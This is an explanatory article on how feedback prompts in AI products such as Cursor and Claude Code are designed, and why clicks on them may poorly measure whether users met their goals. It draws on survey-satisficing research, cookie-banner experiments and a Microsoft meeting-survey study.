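# Designing feedback prompts that measure whether an AI system met its users' goals

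## What feedback prompts are and where the answers go

A feedback prompt is any request inside a product for the user to rate or comment on what the system did. Makers of AI products use them a lot because they often cannot tell whether a chatbot's answer or generated code helped the user. They turn the answers into a satisfaction metric, such as the share of sessions that users rated good, and use it to guide product decisions. They would like to measure whether the user reached the user goal, meaning whatever that person was trying to get done. Whether the user reached that goal, how they felt when the prompt appeared, and which button they pressed are three different things.

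### Two prompts in coding tools

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent, a model that does programming work in many steps by editing files and running commands. After some of these steps, Cursor shows a pop-up that asks "How did the agent do?" In 2026 A_K2, a user on the company's forum, reported seeing ten of these pop-ups in ten minutes, all in one chat, and asked for a way to turn them off. A staff member replied that there wasn't one, and guessed that they themselves saw the pop-up about once every ten chats. Staff later found that a configuration issue had made the prompt appear much more often than intended for some users, including A_K2. The company fixed the issue and apologised.

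In an issue unrelated to that bug, another user asked how to disable the prompt. Cursor's staff replied that the prompt was expected to appear, that no setting turned it off completely, and that they had logged a request for an opt-out but could not give a date for it.

The bug probably affected Cursor's satisfaction figures as well as annoying its users. Someone who sees ten prompts in ten minutes can submit ten ratings, while a colleague submits one or none. Unless Cursor counts each person once, its figures for that period gave extra weight to the people it interrupted most.

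Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a similar prompt: "How is Claude doing this session?" An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation calls the survey "a simple product satisfaction metric" and lists the possible answers as 1, 2, 3 or dismiss, without labels for the numbers. The more recent and fuller version, *Data usage*, treats pressing "Dismiss" as a response and says that Anthropic records only the rating, not the session's transcript, inputs or outputs.

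In a Hacker News discussion from late 2025, copied on the site frontpage, Boris Cherny, an engineer on the Claude Code team, described a practice slightly broader than that promise. He wrote that the rating arrives with some metadata, such as the operating system and the terminal program. A participant pointed out that the documentation mentioned only a number, and the more recent version still mentions only the rating. The difference is small for privacy but matters more for measurement, because the metadata would let the company compare ratings between groups of users.

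After the rating, Claude Code may show a second prompt asking for permission to look at the session transcript. If the user chooses "Yes", the software removes recognisable API keys (passwords that programs use) and uploads the conversation, including source code. Anthropic keeps it for up to six months. "No" sends nothing, and "Don't ask again" also stops the follow-up from appearing in future sessions. Users can turn the survey off or set the probability that it appears, but only through a configuration setting.

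### The common forms

Most feedback prompts take one of five forms, and products often combine them, for instance by putting a star scale inside a pop-up.

| Form | Who starts it | What the user has to do | What one answer refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs beside a response | The user | Click once, sometimes then give a reason | One response |
| Pop-up after a task | The product | Choose an option or close the pop-up, often in the middle of other work | The latest step, or the whole session |
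| Star scale | Usually the product | Place the experience on a scale, typically from one to five | A whole call, purchase or session |
| Side-by-side choice | The product | Read two responses and pick one | Which of the two is better |
| Free text | Either | Put a judgement into words | Whatever the user thinks worth mentioning |

In a side-by-side comparison, users pick the response they prefer, but both may have been useless for the task. With thumbs or stars, users rate a single response, but whether the rating counts can depend on what they do after clicking. A customer of Moveworks, which makes AI assistants for workplaces, complained in *Submit Thumbs up/positive feedback directly* (2024) that a thumbs-up opened a window with an optional comment field and a submit button. The customer wanted a thumbs-up to count immediately and a thumbs-down to keep the extra steps, since the reason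 for a bad rating helps a company improve. Moveworks marked the request as delivered.

Some feedback prompts ask for a written explanation only after a low rating, which makes praise easier to give than criticism. In a Hacker News discussion, one commenter noticed that Microsoft Teams asked for an explanation when they gave a video call two stars but not when they gave it four, and guessed that many people choose four or five stars to close the window. Another replied that a good call leaves nothing to explain. Both are probably right. Asking only unhappy users for details is reasonable if the aim is to find faults, but the rating then depends partly on how willing the user is to write an explanation.

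Free-text questions take the most effort to answer, but can come closest to measuring whether users met their goals. In a separate Anthropic product for business customers, administrators can write surveys for their own staff. Anthropic's *Create surveys for your organization* describes a default question about the most valuable thing the person has recently done with Claude, and how they could tell that the outcome was better than it would have been without it. Other default questions ask about time and what would break if the team lost access. Each survey takes about 90 seconds and appears once per person, at a break in the work. Dismissing it counts as declining. An administrator learns far more from one such answer than from a numeric rating, but should expect far fewer people to give one.

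### One rating and its three uses

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to repair a failing test. The survey appears while the developer is reading the result, and the developer presses 2. According to Anthropic's guide to monitoring the tool, the software writes one record when the survey appears and another when the user responds, and a customer company can have both sent to its own systems. Each record includes the time and an identifier shared by the two. The second also includes the user's selection, but neither includes the reason for it.

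Usually the first use of the rating is a figure on a dashboard, a page of charts that a product team watches. Someone has to decide what to divide by what, and the choice can matter more than the ratings do. Take some invented numbers. The survey appears 1,000 times. Users press a number 300 times, and 240 of those presses are a 3, the top rating. They press Dismiss 500 times and ignore the survey 200 times. The share of top ratings is then

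- 240 / 300 = 80% of numerical ratings,
- 240 / 800 = 30% of responses, if a dismissal counts as a response,
- 240 / 1,000 = 24% of surveys shown.

All three correctly describe the same clicks, so anyone judging a reported satisfaction figure should first find out the denominator, how often the prompt appeared, and how often people closed it without rating.

Cherny wrote that Anthropic's survey is "just for vibes" and that it helps the team notice and prevent incidents in which the product gets worse. A rough number can serve that purpose. If about the same share of users press a key without thinking every day, a sudden fall in the average is still a reason to look for a fault. The same number would be much weaker evidence that 80% of sessions went well.

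A second use is to compare two versions of a product. In an A/B test, the company randomly assigns users to version A or B and compares a measure, such as the share of good ratings, between the groups. The groups should otherwise be alike, so a difference too large to be luck suggests that the version caused it. If 80% of ratings are good under A and 83% under B, the company may well release B. This only works if people rate the thing that differs between the versions. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion objected that Claude Code often showed its survey at the start of a session, before anyone could have formed a view of whatever the company was testing. Cherny replied that this was a bug and that the team had fixed it a few days earlier. He did not say whether Anthropic uses the survey in A/B tests. But the objection applies to any company that uses a survey this way, because a rating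 given before the work starts can't show which version is better.

The third use is training. A reward model is trained to predict ratings or preferences so that it can stand in for human raters. A company trains it on conversations and the ratings users gave them. The main model, the one users talk to, then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and the company adjusts the main model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Each rating used this way has a small effect on what every later user sees, and errors in the ratings can pass into the main model's behaviour.

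Not every rating can be used to train a reward model, which needs the conversation as well as the score. A Claude Code survey answer arrives without the conversation, and Anthropic also rules out training its models on the survey answers or on the transcripts that people share in the follow-up. Key Discussions' blog post *Don’t even “Dismiss” the “How is Claude doing this session?” prompt*, by a paying customer of OpenAI and Anthropic, quotes both companies' policies on thumbs ratings. Under the OpenAI wording, the company may use the entire conversation for training after a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Under the Anthropic wording, the company stores the whole related conversation for up to five years and may train on it. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may also train on unrated chats and coding sessions from consumer users who have chosen to allow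 it.

Cursor has been less specific about how it uses the responses. In the forum thread *Instrusive marketing needs to stop*, a paying user objected to the pop-up in a version from May 2026, and a staff member replied that the responses help the company "better refine model behavior" and improve the product. That could mean that Cursor trains a reward model on them or that its engineers review them in charts.

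### Ratings, behaviour and the goal behind them

Ratings, votes and comments are explicit feedback, which users give deliberately. Companies also collect implicit feedback, which means they infer satisfaction from what people do. If someone rephrases the same request three times, the first two answers probably failed. If someone keeps an edit the AI made, it was probably at least acceptable. Claude Code counts how often users accept or reject the agent's proposed edits, and Anthropic's dashboard for business customers shows the suggestion accept rate beside the number of daily active users.

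Implicit feedback involves no pop-up, so nobody gives it to dismiss one, but it still needs interpretation. In Claude Code's records, an "accept" can come from a rule that approves edits automatically, in which case nobody looked at the edit before Claude Code applied it. When a user closes a permission request without answering, the software records a reject, although the user may only have wanted to do something else first.

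Explicit and implicit feedback are both proxies, quantities that a company measures in place of the one that matters. The people at Cursor want to know whether the developer's program works now, and they use clicks on a pop-up as a proxy because clicks are easy to collect and count. How far they can trust a proxy depends on what else affects it.

### What the click can mean

A user may click a rating in a feedback prompt because it is the quickest way back to work, but the prompt's designer reads the click as a judgement of how the agent did. A rating given only to make the prompt go away is a closing answer. If the user closes the prompt without giving a rating, that is a dismissal, and the company gets no answer. A closing answer goes into the satisfaction metric, where it looks the same as a considered rating.

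Users can also submit ratings by accident. Claude Code users type a digit to answer the survey, but they also type their instructions to the agent, so the software can confuse the two. One user in the Hacker News discussion reported that when they started a numbered to-do list, the first digit submitted a rating. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists an April fix for a related fault, in which the survey's shortcut keys fired when people typed them at the end of a longer instruction. Another fix that month was for surveys that reappeared straight after the user dismissed one. Some low ratings may be deliberate, as another participant in the discussion advised everyone to give such pop-ups the lowest possible score in protest. Unconsidered ratings are therefore not always flattering, and a designer can't correct for them by simply lowering the average.

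A visible "Dismiss" option should reduce answers given just to close the prompt, since dismissing takes no more effort than rating, but not everyone trusts it. The Key Discussions blogger pressed the key for "Dismiss", saw a message for about two seconds thanking them for their feedback, and decided it was safest to leave the prompt alone. The blogger feared that dismissing the prompt might allow the session to be used for training. Anthropic's documentation contradicts this, but most users will not have read it when the prompt appears.

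It is not publicly known how many of the clicks on these two prompts are made just to close them. The forum posts and comments show that the prompts irritate some people, that some ratings have been accidents, and that at least one person suspects others of picking high scores to close a window. They can't be used to estimate a percentage, because people who write complaints are not a random sample of users. The remark about high scores was also about Teams, not a coding tool, and two others in the same exchange said that Teams users can close the window without rating. One of them said they always do.

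## Why people answer a prompt in order to close it

A user who sees a feedback prompt in the middle of a task can think about how the system did and give a considered rating, press any rating to get rid of the prompt, dismiss it, or ignore it and work around it. Their choice depends on how much time and effort each option takes and what they get in return.

### Costs and benefits in seconds

*Rating* (Sparling and Sen, 2011) describes rating as a trade in which users give time and mental effort in return for fun, better recommendations or a new feature. They keep rating as long as the benefits seem to outweigh the time and effort. Someone who rates twenty films on a film site can see the benefit in better suggestions. A developer who rates a coding session usually gets no visible benefit, and if the ratings do improve the product, the developer gets the improvement whether or not they rated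 anything. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) examined how 32 products with generative AI features collect feedback, and found that one common problem was inattention to what users gain.

The time it takes to answer is easier to measure. Sparling and Sen timed 348 people as they rated films and product reviews on four different scales. With thumbs up or down, a film took 3.91 seconds on average and a product review 15.47 seconds. They suggest that rating has two stages, first recalling or experiencing the item and then evaluating it. The reviews took longer because people had to read them on the page. Rating a coding session is more like rating a review, since the developer has to look at what the agent changed before judging it. It probably takes longer than fifteen seconds, because checking that a program works can take minutes.

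The four options are easier to compare if the benefits are also measured in seconds, as the time the user would willingly give up for them. Suppose a pop-up has three large rating buttons and a small X in the corner. A considered rating takes 15 seconds, pressing any button takes 2, and closing the pop-up with the X takes 3.8. The extra 1.8 seconds comes from a cookie-banner experiment described below, in which closing a banner took that much longer than pressing a visible "accept" or "reject". Ignoring the pop-up requires no action, but the pop-up covers part of the output, and reading around it adds 6 seconds. The user would give up 5 seconds to let the company know what they think. The figures of 2, 6 and 5 seconds are invented.

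| Option | Cost (seconds) | Benefit (seconds) | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considered rating | 15 | 5 | −10 |
| Closing answer | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Dismissal | 3.8 | 0 | −3.8 |
| Ignoring the prompt | 6 | 0 | −6 |

All four options leave this user worse off than if the prompt had never appeared, and the closing answer is the least bad. More generally, let T be the time a considered rating takes, b the value the user puts on being heard, r the time it takes to press any rating, d the time it takes to dismiss, and w the cost of working around the prompt. Some people also dislike entering a rating they don't mean, so let h be the number of seconds they would spend to avoid it. A closing answer is then the best option when

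r + h < T − b, r + h < d, and r + h < w.

In the example, h is zero. If the user would spend at least 2 seconds to avoid giving a meaningless rating, dismissing the prompt is the better choice, because 2 + 2 is more than 3.8. If closing the prompt is as easy as rating, as in Claude Code's survey, d equals r, and the slightest reluctance to rate makes closing it the better choice. If there is no close button, d is in effect infinite, and someone who doesn't want to give an opinion can only rate or put up with the prompt. If the prompt sits in an unused corner of the screen, w is close to zero, and ignoring it is the best choice.

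In this example, a considered rating is worthwhile only when b is above 13 seconds, which might happen when the agent has just deleted someone's work or saved them an afternoon. People with strong opinions will therefore be overrepresented among the considered ratings.

Repeated prompts increase all the burdens on the user. A_K2, the Cursor user who saw ten pop-ups in ten minutes, would have needed two and a half of those minutes to give considered ratings at 15 seconds each, but only 20 seconds to give answers just to close the pop-ups.

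People don't do this arithmetic when a pop-up appears, but the account only requires that they choose an option more often when it takes less effort. Sparling and Sen's data are consistent with that. Their participants rated 73.9% of items when given thumbs but 67.9% when given a 100-point slider, which took longer to use. They had volunteered for a rating study and earned points for speed and accuracy, so interrupted users may well be more sensitive to effort.

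A hurried user may also choose whichever rating closes the prompt fastest, such as a high score when only low scores lead to a request for an explanation. *Rating device that imposes differential time costs to improve information quality* (2023), a patent, applies this idea with a slider whose starting position and friction make some scores take longer to enter than others. According to its abstract, scores then correlated more strongly with objective service quality, and the best results came when the extra time was proportional to a score's distance from the median. A patent abstract is weak evidence, but the claim fits the idea that a second or two can change what people report.

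### Satisficing

The psychologist Jon Krosnick gave the standard account of low-effort survey answers in 1991, in which answering a question well takes four steps. The respondent works out what the question means, searches their memory for what is relevant, combines it into a judgement, and chooses the option that best fits that judgement. Satisficing means giving an answer that is good enough to move on, with less thought than the question needs. In the weak form, people go through all four steps carelessly and take the first answer that seems acceptable. In the strong form, they skip the memory search and the judgement, and choose an answer that looks reasonable. They might agree with any statement they are given, rate every item the same, or say "don't know".

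Krosnick's account makes satisficing more likely when the task is difficult, and less likely when the respondent is able and motivated. A pop-up that asks "How did the agent do?" does badly on all three counts:

- *Difficulty.* The question looks simple, but the agent may have fixed one bug, introduced another and explained both well. The user has to decide which of these counts, and whether the question is about the last step or the whole session.
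- *Ability.* A beginner may have no way to tell whether the code is correct. An expert may be able to tell, but not while holding the next three steps of a task in their head.
- *Motivation.* The user didn't ask for the question, has other work to do, and sees no effect from the answer.

Satisficing and closing answers overlap but differ. Someone who presses "good" because the session felt fine, without checking the code, is satisficing in the weak sense, and their rating still carries some information about how the session felt. Others press it because it was the nearest button. That is a closing answer, and it carries no information about the session. An easier question should help weak satisficers, but it will do much less for people giving closing answers, who may not have read it.

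### Habituation

Habituation happens when people have seen the same kind of prompt so many times that they stop paying attention to it and respond automatically. It depends on earlier prompts, whereas a user can satisfice on the first one they ever see. It can also affect people who would have been happy to answer. They might close a prompt without reading it, even if the question is easy, well written, and about something they care about.

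How much repetition this takes depends on what people have to learn. *Quantifying the Impact of Making and Breaking Interface Habits* (2020) describes an experiment in which dialogs resembling phone notifications appeared on top of whatever participants were doing. Participants had to select the correct image to clear each dialog, and in the habit phase each correct image always appeared in the same place. They completed an average of 130 dialogs per phase, more than the 80 repetitions that earlier work had recommended for response times to level off. Researchers take this leveling off as a sign that a response has become automatic.

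Cursor's staff member guessed a rate of about one pop-up every ten chats. At that rate, a user would need about 800 chats to reach 80 pop-ups, while A_K2 would have reached 80 in 80 minutes. This is only a rough guide because learning where to tap is narrower than learning not to read. Users also bring habits from other software, so years of other pop-ups may have trained them to respond by reflex to a new product's first prompt.

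Faster answers alone don't prove that people have stopped thinking. Sparling and Sen's participants took 12.5 seconds per item on their first page of ratings and 8.4 seconds on their fourth, in a study that rewarded accuracy as well as speed. Some of that speedup probably came from practice.

### Evidence from consent dialogs

The closest large-scale evidence on how people treat feedback prompts comes from consent dialogs, the boxes that ask people to accept a licence, a privacy policy or cookies. Like a feedback prompt, a consent dialog interrupts someone who came to do something else, and the company that shows it records the click as a decision.

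Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, tested twelve versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite requests and button texts that pointed to a voluntary decision made consent less likely, although research in social psychology had suggested that politeness would increase it. People accepted more often the more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement. Böhme and Köpsell think ubiquitous licence agreements have trained people to accept without reading, and that unusual wording breaks the routine. They also think politeness has a small positive effect, which the stronger effect of habit hides.

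The experiment randomised what the dialog looked like, so the effect of resemblance is well supported. It didn't randomise how many licence agreements people had seen before, so habituation is an inference, though a plausible one. The timing data also support it. Sauro, in *Do Users Read License Agreements?*, quotes Böhme and Köpsell's finding that more than half of the users took less than 8 seconds, too short to read the notice. Sauro's own logs, from about 2,500 people installing consumer software, show a median of 6 seconds on the licence page. These people had agreed to give the software company feedback, so they were probably more cooperative than most.

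People seem to treat cookie notices similarly. Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, tested different notices on more than 80,000 visitors to a German shopping site. In the experiment that varied the number of choices, visitors took a median of 4 seconds over a notice with "accept" and "decline" buttons, the same as for a notice that offered no choice. Notices that let people choose by category or by company took 7 or 8 seconds. Having to accept or decline added no time to the typical response, so most people probably gave that choice little thought.

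In the same study, visitors interacted most with notices at the bottom left of the window and least with bars across the top. The researchers attributed this mainly to how important the covered content was. A prompt that covers important content gets more clicks, but the extra clicks may come from people who only want to see what is behind it.

A click on "agree" is also weak evidence that the person understood what they agreed to. In the randomised experiment in *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026), some versions of the interface let people consent regardless of their score on a comprehension quiz. In those versions, 97.3% of participants who scored below 80% consented. Many of them might have made the same choice after reading carefully, but the company couldn't have known that from the click.

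### The cookie-banner experiment

The most detailed evidence comes from *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025), which measured people's choices on the websites they normally use. The researchers recruited US adults online, 563 of them in the main sample, and had them install a browser extension that replaced websites' cookie banners with its own, or added one where there was none. Each banner offered some combination of "accept all", "reject all" and "cookie settings", plus an X in the corner. Whenever a participant reached a new site, the extension showed one of six designs at random. It passed the participant's choice on to the website where it could, so that the choice took effect.

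Participants first visited 20 sites that the researchers had assigned, then browsed as usual for a week. The baseline banner showed all three options without favouring acceptance or rejection:

| Response to the baseline banner | Assigned sites | Ordinary browsing |
|---|---|---|
| Accept all | 65% | 61% |
| Reject all | 24% | 14% |
| Close without choosing | 8% | 22% |
| Average time spent | 5.25 seconds | 7.34 seconds |

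People closed without choosing almost three times as often once they were browsing for their own purposes, making this the second most common response after accepting. The phases always came in the same order, so some of the change could be due to time passing. Still, a company that tries out a feedback prompt on paid testers should expect real users to close it more often.

Hiding an option affected people's choices much more than changing the order or colour of the options. When the banner left out "reject all", so that people had to go through the settings menu to reject, rejections fell by 17.8 percentage points on the assigned sites and 9.4 points in ordinary browsing. When it left out "accept all", acceptance in ordinary browsing fell by 43 points. Few of the people who would otherwise have accepted went into the menu to do so. Most closed the banner instead, and closing rose by 30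 points, to about half of all responses. Putting "accept all" at the top raised acceptance by 3.8 points in ordinary browsing, and greying out the other options had no further detectable effect.

In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues found an effect in the same direction. In their field experiment with 40 people, removing the opt-out button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. They found no difference between a banner and a barrier that blocks the page. This is some evidence against the view that people click mainly to clear an obstruction, though a sample of 40 can't settle it.

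A feedback prompt needs a visible way to close it. Hiding the close button raises d, as defined earlier, and many people will then choose whatever is still on the screen. If that is a row of ratings, the company collects more ratings but learns less from each.

People also need to know what closing a prompt does. In Farronato and colleagues' final survey, 52.2% of participants believed that closing the banner meant rejecting cookies, while most US websites treat it as acceptance. Only 21.7% thought it meant accepting. The blogger who was afraid to press "Dismiss" in Claude Code had a similar problem, and more users may share it than Anthropic would expect.

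Some people clicked "accept all" for reasons other than getting rid of the banner. When the researchers asked people why they had accepted, 38.6% said they trusted the website and 21.9% said it was convenient. Such self-reports are unreliable, and "convenient" is easier to admit than "I didn't read it", but they are a useful check on the assumption that all fast clicks are meaningless.

*Designing Consent* (Lin, 2026), a later version of the same paper, adds a survey of a separate US sample and a European one. Privacy attitudes and preferences about consent interfaces were consistent across the groups, so the results are less likely to come from an unusual set of participants. However, the new samples answered questions and didn't use the banners.

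### Does showing a prompt more often make people careless?

Farronato and colleagues found that people made similar choices whether they saw banners more or less often. Their experiment tested whether fatigue makes people think less about each prompt as they see more of them. They randomly assigned participants to see a banner at most every 10 minutes or at most every 60 minutes. The first group saw banners on 53% of the sites they visited and the second on 30%. The estimated effect on closing was −0.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 points either way.

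This is evidence against the simple account, but other versions could still be true. The researchers point out that the two groups' exposure didn't differ much, and an effect of 5 points on a base of 22% would matter but could have gone undetected. The average participant also saw only about 42 of the study's banners, compared with 80 repetitions in the work on interface habits. Alternatively, the habit may have been fully formed before the study began, in which case a few more banners would change nothing.

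Closing did rise by about two points with each day in the study, but the researchers didn't randomise time, and they think the most likely reason is that participants became less engaged with the study. A company that shows a feedback prompt half as often will annoy people less, but this experiment gives no reason to expect more careful answers from those who still see one.

### Where the analogy fails

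A consent choice affects the person who makes it. Accepting cookies lets companies track that person, and rejecting cookies may make a site work less well. A rating usually changes nothing for the user. Users therefore have less reason to think about a rating than about a cookie banner, and the share who click only to close the prompt could be higher. Some thumbs ratings do allow a company to keep the conversation, but few users will think of this when they click.

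The consequences of consent clicks also push people towards "accept". Utz and colleagues found that people often accepted because they assumed they couldn't use the website otherwise, and with a licence agreement that assumption is correct. People don't have to give a particular rating to use a product. A careless click on a consent dialog is therefore usually "accept", but a careless click on a feedback prompt might land on the top rating, the nearest one or the middle one. The consent experiments can't show whether answers given to close a prompt raise or lower a satisfaction metric.

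Estimates of how many people will dismiss a feedback prompt, or answer it only to close it, have to come from experiments on rating prompts, such as one that tested versions of the pop-up for a workplace survey about meetings. The 22% who closed a cookie banner and the 21.9% who accepted for convenience are not estimates of these shares.

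## A workplace survey that tested its own pop-up

*Meeting effectiveness and inclusiveness* (Hosseinkashi, Pool and colleagues, 2023) describes a pop-up that Microsoft built into a video-meeting product. The software picked meetings at random and showed the pop-up to everyone as they left. Its two questions asked how effective the meeting had been at achieving the business goals and how included the person had felt. People could answer each with one to five stars, press Cancel, or do nothing, in which case the pop-up disappeared after 30 seconds. The researchers first tried it on Microsoft staff and then ran it at five other companies in 2022.

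An AI company that wants to know whether users reached their goals would have to ask something much like the effectiveness question. Almost all the answers to both questions were favourable:

| Rating | Effective | Included |
|---|---|---|
| 5 stars | 82% | 86% |
| 4 stars | 12% | 10% |
| 3 stars | 3% | 3% |
| 2 stars | 1% | 1% |
| 1 star | 1% | 1% |

Rating skew means that answers cluster at one end of the scale. This makes a satisfaction metric less useful, because a product that already gets five stars from 82% of raters has little room to show improvement. The researchers use the term in a stronger sense, to mean a tendency to give four or five stars regardless of the experience. The table can't establish that tendency, because most of the meetings may have been fine, or people may use five stars to mean that nothing went wrong.

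### The page after a low rating

In the original design, anyone who gave fewer than five stars then saw a second page, so five stars was the fastest rating to give. The second page asked what would have made the meeting better and offered 13 options, such as an agenda or better time management, along with a comment box.

To see whether this mattered, the researchers tested both versions on about 8,000 users for six weeks. They randomly assigned people to the one-page or two-page version and showed the survey after 10% of their meetings. Significantly fewer people gave five stars to both questions in the one-page version. The experiment supports the direction of the effect, but the researchers don't report its size, so designers have no figure to plan with.

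Users could avoid the second page on purpose only if they knew about it. Someone with 56 meetings a month, the researchers' cutoff elsewhere between few and many, would have seen the survey about eight times in six weeks. That is probably enough to learn that giving five stars ends the survey.

Saving effort isn't the only possible explanation. The second page also asked people to criticise how their colleagues had run the meeting, with options including more respectful and inclusive language, and some people may have given five stars to avoid that. The cause could also be technical. If the software discarded a three-star rating when the user pressed Cancel on the second page, the two-page version would have lost honest low ratings. All three explanations are reasons to remove the page, but only saving effort is about closing answers.

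### How often the pop-up appeared

Another experiment, with 4,600 users over two weeks, varied how often people saw the survey. The trigger rate is the share of eligible meetings after which the pop-up appears, and the cool-down is the minimum time before the same person sees it again. The researchers compared trigger rates of 1%, 5% and 15% without a cool-down, and 15% with a seven-day cool-down. The group with the cool-down gave the fewest double five-star ratings. The researchers concluded that a high trigger rate without a cool-down can make ratings more skewed. For the outside companies, they chose the one-page survey, a 10% trigger rate and a seven-day cool-down.

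If fatigue caused the skew, the 1% group should have done at least as well as the cool-down group, since most people in the 1% group would have seen the pop-up once or never. But the 1% group may have produced too few answers to tell. With 1,150 people in each group, 25 meetings each and the 15% response rate of an earlier version of the pop-up, a 1% trigger rate yields only about 40 answers. The group size and number of meetings are rough guesses.

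The cool-down also changed whose ratings the researchers collected. Without one, people with many meetings see the pop-up more often. People in the study also gave more five-star ratings on days when they had more meetings. Limiting everyone to one pop-up a week means the busiest people contribute a smaller share of the ratings, so the five-star rate could fall even if nobody rated differently.

A separate analysis partly deals with this problem by comparing people who had seen the survey a similar number of times. Double five-star ratings fell by 1.6% once seven days had passed since a person's last survey. That supports a cool-down, but the effect is small. The cookie-banner experiment found no effect of frequency on people's choices, but it could easily have missed one of that size.

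### Answers given within four seconds

The researchers also recorded how long people took to answer. Following earlier work on response speed, they removed every response completed within four seconds, or two seconds per question. This lowered the share of people who gave five stars to both questions by 14 percentage points. The share of four- and five-star ratings on each question fell by only 3%, so a metric that combined four- and five-star ratings would have hidden most of the change.

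A fall of 14 points means fast answers were common. If 82% of people gave five stars to one question and 86% to the other, at least 68% gave five stars to both. To lower that share from 68% to 54%, the filter would have to remove about 30 of every 100 answers, even if every answer it removed was a double five. If the starting share were higher, it would have to remove more. The researchers say their filters together removed 39% of the ratings from the outside companies, which is consistent with this estimate.

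Some of these fast answers may be sincere rather than attempts to close the survey. Someone who has just left a good meeting and has seen the survey before can honestly press five stars twice in four seconds. A person with mixed feelings needs longer to decide, so a time filter removes easy favourable judgements along with careless ones. The researchers say the filter improved data quality because it reduced skew, but this assumes that less skewed ratings are better.

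### Stars, words and bits

Hosseinkashi and colleagues took another idea from *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (Garg and Johari, 2018), a randomised trial on a website where clients hire freelancers. Clients gave the top rating 80.6% of the time on a numeric scale, but at most 35.8% on scales that described each option in words. Each worded scale had three positive options, one neutral and two negative, so that satisfied clients could distinguish good work from exceptional work.

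For the meeting survey, the researchers emailed 2,000 employees and randomly assigned each to one of two versions. One used stars, and the other offered "Not Effective", "Somewhat Effective", "Effective", "Quite Effective" and "Very Effective", with matching options for inclusiveness. About 18% of those sent the star version answered, as did 17% of those sent the worded one, or roughly 350 people. The worded answers were much more spread out.

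The researchers measured the spread with Shannon entropy. If p₁ to p₅ are the shares of people who choose each of the five options, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + p₅ log₂ p₅).

Entropy is measured in bits. It is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out which option someone chose, if the questions are as efficient as possible. Entropy is zero when everyone chooses five stars, because there is nothing to find out. It reaches its maximum of log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, when people choose all five options equally often.

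| Survey | Effective | Included |
|---|---|---|
| Pop-up with stars | about 0.9 bits | about 0.8 bits |
| Email with stars | 1.44 bits | 1.48 bits |
| Email with worded options | 2.07 bits | 2.04 bits |

The pop-up figures are calculated from the percentages in the first table. Only the two email rows come from a randomised comparison, in which replacing stars with worded options raised entropy by 44% for effectiveness and 38% for inclusiveness. The difference between the pop-up and the emailed stars is almost as large, but different people answered in different circumstances. Cutler, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2021), in *Meeting Effectiveness and Inclusiveness in Remote Collaboration*, had found a similar gap. In the pop-up, 94% of ratings were four or five stars, while in an anonymous emailed survey with worded options, 83% of people called their meeting effective and 80% called it inclusive.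 That comparison is also loose, because the email survey came before the pandemic and the pop-up during it.

Higher entropy doesn't mean that the answers are more accurate. If everyone picked a star at random, the entropy would be 2.32 bits and the ratings would contain no information about the meetings. What a company needs is the information that ratings carry about quality:

information about quality = H(rating) − H(rating, given the quality).

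The last term is the spread among ratings of equally good meetings, which comes from mood, carelessness and different ideas of what a star means. A rating therefore can't convey more information than its entropy, so the effectiveness question in the pop-up could convey at most about 0.9 bits about a meeting, however honest the raters were. Worded options raised that limit, but the email test can't show how much of the extra spread reflected real differences between meetings.

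### People who were short of time

Hosseinkashi and colleagues found that people whose next meeting began within five minutes had a 2% lower response rate and gave lower ratings. If people pressed five stars because they were in a hurry, this group should have given higher ratings, so the researchers concluded that back-to-back meetings don't cause the skew toward five stars.

This counts against the simplest version of the hurry explanation. However, the fastest way to deal with this pop-up was to ignore it, since it disappeared by itself and could no longer cover the meeting, which was over. Some hurried people who would otherwise have pressed five stars may have ignored it, leaving a larger share of answers from people with complaints. How much this could matter depends on whether the 2% is relative or in percentage points. Two points would be a substantial loss from a response rate of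 about 15%, the figure Cutler and colleagues reported. It is also possible that meetings squeezed in before other meetings are worse.

People with more meetings in a day were less likely to answer, but those who did were more likely to give five stars. This fits the idea that tired people choose the easiest favourable answer. It could also reflect differences between people, since someone with eight meetings a day may have a job that consists of meetings and may run many of them. The time of day made no difference to the ratings.

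The researchers also grouped users by their behaviour over the previous month. Those who rated few of their meetings gave the least skewed ratings. A company that averages all its ratings gives the most weight to the people who answer most readily, whose ratings in this study were among the least varied.

### Whether the less skewed ratings were truer

Nobody had an independent measure of how good the meetings were. Comparing several people's ratings of the same meeting would have helped a little, but only 3% of meetings had more than one. The one-page survey, the cool-down, the time filter and the worded options all reduced skew, but they may not have made the ratings more accurate.

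The ratings did contain some information. People who took part in the conversation had about four times the odds of giving a good inclusiveness rating, after adjustment for other features of the meeting. The researchers also trained a model to predict good ratings from data such as meeting length, call quality and use of video. Between a meeting that a user had rated well and one that a user hadn't, the model would pick the well-rated one 65% of the time for effectiveness and 72% for inclusiveness, compared with 50% for guessing. This suggests testing any change to a feedback prompt by checking whether it makes the ratings agree better with such data. For example, if removing fast answers makes the ratings agree better with dropped calls and broken audio, those answers were probably mostly noise.

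Garg and Johari had a better way to check ratings, because they could see whether clients hired the same freelancer again. After the top rating on a worded scale that compared freelancers with others the client had hired, rehiring was 1.56 times as common as average. After the top numeric rating, it was 1.18 times as common. Part of this gap exists because four in five freelancers received the top numeric rating, so rehiring in that group couldn't be far above average. Clients who gave a lower numeric rating almost never rehired, so the numeric scale was already enough to identify disappointing work, and the worded scale added distinctions among satisfied clients. This is good evidence that worded scales can provide more real information, although a company that mainly wants to find failures may gain less from them.

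### Criticising colleagues and criticising machines

People may rate meetings highly because they don't want to criticise the colleagues who ran them. *Reputation inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) attributes rising scores in online marketplaces to raters' wish not to harm the seller. According to the abstract of an earlier version, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), raters were candid while their feedback was private, and scores began to inflate when it became public.

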